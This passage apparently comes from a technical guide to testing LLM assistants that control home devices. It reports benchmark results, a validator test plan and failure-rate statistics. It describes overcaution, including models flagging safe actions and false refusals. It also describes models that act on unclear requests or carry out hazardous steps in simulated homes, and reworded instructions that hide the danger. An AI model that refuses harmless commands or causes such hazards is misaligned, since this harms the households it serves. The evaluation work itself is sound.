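| Automation whose trigger failed the check | 12.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 5.4% |
| Too many function calls | none | none | none | 28.7% |

In one case, a person asked the model to start a bathroom water heater. The model found the right heater and read that its start function needed a mode, a water quantity and a temperature. It supplied only the mode, so the simulator rejected the call. In another case, the model was limited to ten calls to prepare a reception room for guests. It used most of them to inspect lamps, adjusted one lamp, and ran out of calls before it reached the air conditioning or the music.

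A validator or a strict schema can catch a missing or empty value, but not a model that asks when it should act or acts when it should ask. Both errors were common in one-pass mode, where 24.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were needless questions and 23.9% were actions taken when it should have asked. A needless question only wastes time, but acting on an unclear request can change the wrong device.

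### Results for newer models

Outside researchers have had trouble running newer models on the same tasks. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SynthDCB*, looked for a public copy of the full *SMH-Bench* task set and had found none by 19 November 2026. Their own test covers homes, cars and phones, with 2,560 tasks in simulators that execute the commands. It includes 170 impossible requests and 101 that are only partly possible. For these, the model has to report what it can't do and why, and still complete any part that it can. Six very small models scored below 9% overall. These are the results for six of the other 16:

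| Model | Home tasks | All tasks | Impossible requests | Partly possible requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.5% | 88.8% | 92.4% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.4% | 82.6% | 63.5% | 75.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.2% | 82.0% | 89.2% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.3% | 79.6% | 75.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 53.8% | 55.3% | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 35.4% | 34.7% | 45.5% | 18.8% |

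GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same overall score, but Terra failed on more than a third of the impossible requests and Astra on about a tenth. For a home with a gas oven, that difference matters more than the overall score. A pass requires both avoiding a wrong command and reporting the right reason, so in some of these failures the model may only have reported the wrong reason.

Astra's lower overall score comes partly from how the test counts answers. When asked for a list of devices, Astra succeeded only 4.3% of the time, but 129 of its 132 failed attempts included the correct list along with an extra, unrequested answer.

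The strongest models rarely failed at operating a single device. About three-quarters of Astra's failures came from misreading a complex request or failing to coordinate its parts. In a separate set of 314 tasks, Astra's success rate was 36.3 percentage points lower when requests were worded vaguely, such as "make the bedroom light a little dimmer", than when a program had written them from a template. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a vague request leaves out the exact value that the answer key expects.

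Small models, the ones a household could run on its own hardware, did much worse. Qwen3.5-4B completed 35.4% of the home tasks here and 56.5% of those in *SMH-Bench*'s interactive mode. The tests differ in their tasks, tools and limits. For example, Zhu and colleagues allowed locally run models 1,024 tokens per response and commercial ones 16,384. A score describes a model under one set of conditions, so a developer has to repeat the test with the product's own prompt, tools and limits.

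*HomeFlow* reports results from the same simulator as *SMH-Bench*, on a different set of 1,678 tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 85.8%, and a model with 8 billion parameters scored 87.0% after training in that simulator. Because the smaller model was trained and tested in the same environment, its score is good evidence that training helps in a known type of home, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

### Testing for harm

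All these scores measure whether the assistant did what the person wanted. Other tests measure whether a model notices danger or causes it.

#### Noticing that something is wrong

In *SmartBench*, Zou, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave records of homes to 13 models and asked whether anything was abnormal. Of the 4,400 records, 2,000 show a home at a single moment and 2,400 list events over time. Half the records in each group are normal. The researchers made the abnormal ones by editing normal records. The abnormal records include a heater and an air conditioner working against each other, a door unlocked while everyone is out, and a kitchen tap running for a long time.

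The main score, F1, combines the share of abnormal records that a model finds (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model and type of record | Abnormal records found | Normal records flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single moment | 68.9% | 5.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, single moment | 85.2% | 29.7% | 79.3% |
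| GPT-5, events over time | 48.8% | 22.2% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, events over time | 91.0% | 78.2% | 67.6% |
| A program that always raises the alarm | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |

The last row gives, for comparison, the calculated scores of a program that flags every record as abnormal. Half the records are abnormal, so its precision is 50%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 66.7%. The best model on events over time had an F1 less than one point higher.

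Real homes are normal most of the time, so false alarms matter more there than in the test. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are abnormal. At the single-moment rates, GPT-5 would find about 69 of them and also flag about 545 normal ones, so only one alarm in nine would be real. Models were also poor at naming the devices responsible, and the best average score was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. For a known conflict, such as a heater and an air conditioner running together, a fixed rule is still better because it gives no false alarms when the records are correct.

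#### Causing harm while completing a task

Researchers have also tested models that control a simulated household robot. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) summarises two early tests. In SafeAgentBench, from 2024, 450 of the 750 tasks were hazardous, and models refused only 5% to 10% of those. IS-Bench, from 2025, used ordinary tasks with hidden risks, with 388 risks across 161 scenarios. According to *EMBGuard* (2026), IS-Bench checks some safety conditions before each action and others only at the end. A check only at the end would miss the hazard if a robot ran a microwave with a metal spoon inside and then took the spoon out.

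*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) uses more crowded scenes. Its 243 household tasks average 96 objects and 12 possible hazards each, and every task has at least one safe solution. The model receives a complete written description of the scene, so its mistakes can't be due to a camera missing something. A simulator then executes the model's plan and checks for hazards before every action and at the end.

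The researchers ran each model with ordinary example plans, and again with three aids: example plans that avoid hazards, written safety guidelines, and an instruction to review the plan before running it.

| Model | Aids | Task completed | No hazard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 93.4% | 37.4% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 90.1% | 84.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | 82.3% | 31.3% | 25.9% |
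| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 78.6% | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | no | 83.1% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | yes | 60.9% | 70.0% | 48.1% |

Without the aids, Gemini 3 Pro completed nearly all the tasks but did only about a third of them safely. Some of the hazards, such as dirty plates and open cupboards, would not injure anyone. But even with some help, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 triggered roughly 15% of the hazards in the second-highest severity class, which includes switching on a microwave with a sponge inside.

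The aids probably helped the models more in the test than they would in a real home. The guidelines summarised the test's hazards, which gave the models a list of what to look for, and nobody can write such a list for every home.

A model that recognises hazards may still fail to avoid them when it plans. In tests by Farag and colleagues, Qwen3-32B correctly classified 92.6% of single actions as safe or unsafe, but at most about half of its plans for whole tasks were free of hazards. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of unsafe actions but also classified 22.7% of safe ones as unsafe, so an assistant that used it as the only check would refuse many harmless commands.

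*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests whether a robot's model will follow an instruction that is dangerous in a particular scene. It takes its hazards from a British system for rating dangers in housing and an international guide to child safety. Each of the 91 hazardous scenes has a plain instruction and three rewritten versions that hide the danger or give an everyday reason for it. The test checks the simulator's state for harm, so a model gets no credit for a warning if it then causes the harm. In another 12 scenes, the instructions call for similar actions but nothing is at risk, which tests for false refusals. With only 12 scenes, a single refusal changes the false-refusal rate by more than eight percentage points.

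### A test plan for the bedroom air conditioner

Published benchmarks don't include a particular household's devices, names and network. A developer can test the bedroom unit directly by introducing one fault at a time:

| Fault | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary values | send setpoints of 15, 16, 24.5, 30 and 31 | accept 16 and 30, reject the others |
| Wrong units | say "set it to 75" in a home that uses Celsius, and send the text `"24 degrees"` as a setpoint | ask what the person means, and reject the text |
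| Forbidden pairs | send a setpoint with fan-only or dry mode, and a fan speed with dry mode | reject the whole command and change nothing |
| Delay | hold a command for 15 seconds when it expires after 10 | discard it and check the state again |
| Change during a delay | switch the unit to heating by hand while a cooling command waits | reject the command because the version number has changed |
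| Lost reply | let the unit act, block its reply and have the software send the command again | the same final settings as after one command |
| Lost command | block the command itself | tell the user that there is no confirmation |
| Renamed device | rename the unit "nursery", then ask to cool the bedroom | report that the bedroom has no air conditioner, or ask |

The validator's rules are few enough to test completely. If each mode has its own form, the validator should accept 156 commands and reject the 150 that set a temperature in dry or fan-only mode. Whenever the code changes, a program can send it all 306 commands, along with values outside the allowed ranges.

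Every test of a refusal needs a matching command that should succeed, because otherwise a validator that rejects everything would pass. For the delay test, the matching case is the same command after five seconds. The developer can also delete one rule from the validator and run the tests again. If they all still pass, none of them was testing that rule.

The expected test results should come from the manufacturer's manual rather than the capability descriptor. The validator relies on the descriptor, so tests based on the same descriptor would not reveal its mistakes.

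A developer can test boundary values and forbidden pairs with the validator alone, but testing delays and lost messages requires a simulator or a bench where they can interrupt the network. The delay and lost-message tests are worth repeating on the real unit, because its firmware may treat a repeated command differently from the simulated unit.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that the assistant handles 300 varied requests without a failure. As with the 300 approved commands in the discussion of confirmation questions, its failure rate is then probably below about 1%, provided that the trials are independent. This limit is the 95% upper bound. For *n* trials without a failure, its exact value is

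1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

At a rate of 1%, a household that gives 50 commands a day would still see one failure every two days.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | At 50 commands a day, up to one failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 days |
| 1,100 | 0.27% | week |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 20 days |
| 55,000 | 0.005% | year |

A system that passed all 1,100 tasks of *SMH-Bench* could still fail every week in use. A single failure during testing raises the upper bound on the system's true failure rate. With one failure in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound is about 1.6%.

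The formula gives too low a bound on the failure rate when trials resemble each other. If the 300 requests are 30 situations in ten wordings each, and the assistant always succeeds or always fails in a given situation, they count as only 30 trials and the bound rises to 9.5%.

An average can also hide how little is known about the most dangerous commands. If only three of the 300 requests involve the oven, the bound for oven commands is 63%. Dangerous devices need their own trials, in numbers based on the possible harm rather than on how often people use them.

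Testing the model and the validator separately can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the model writes no dangerous commands in 300 requests, and the validator rejects all 300 dangerous commands that the developer sends it directly. Each then has a failure rate of at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the validator's misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes, at most about one request in 10,000 sends a dangerous command to the device, or one every 200 days at 50 requests a day. Confidence that both bounds hold is lower, at 90% or more. The calculation also fails if the developer's dangerous commands are easier to recognise than the ones the model would write.

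### Evidence from real homes

Published failure rates from live use are scarce. The clearest comes from *MiCU* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a 4-billion-parameter model built for the Xiaomi Home app. For one week, the model handled half of the app's commands and the older rule-based system handled the rest. Users corrected 4.16% of the older system's actions and 2.59% of the new model's. At the new model's rate, a household giving 50 commands a day would make about 1.3 corrections daily.

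The correction rate is only a rough guide to failures. It leaves out mistakes that nobody notices, such as a heater that comes on in an empty room, and includes corrections by people who changed their minds. It also counts a wrong lamp the same as a wrong heater, so it doesn't measure how often commands are dangerous.

Han and colleagues had experts review 570 complex sessions from an older system and 570 from a new model. The experts judged 47.1% of the older system's actions correct and 78.3% of the new model's. The new model had scored 94.6% on the researchers' own test set of 9,000 commands from user logs. The experts reviewed only complex sessions, which explains at least part of the new model's lower score, but its accuracy in a household with many similar devices may be closer to 78.3% than to 94.6%.

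In a sample of 100 failures with lights, the most common cause was choosing the wrong device when several could fit, and the least common was format errors. This fits the SmartIntent results, where most of the fine-tuned model's remaining mistakes also seemed to be valid commands.

Recall notices and incident reports can reveal hazards that no test included, but they can't be used on their own to calculate a failure rate because they don't include the number of commands that worked. A manufacturer has counts of both failures and successful commands. It could publish how many commands its assistant sent to heaters, ovens and locks, how many the validator or the device refused, and how many led to a complaint or an injury.
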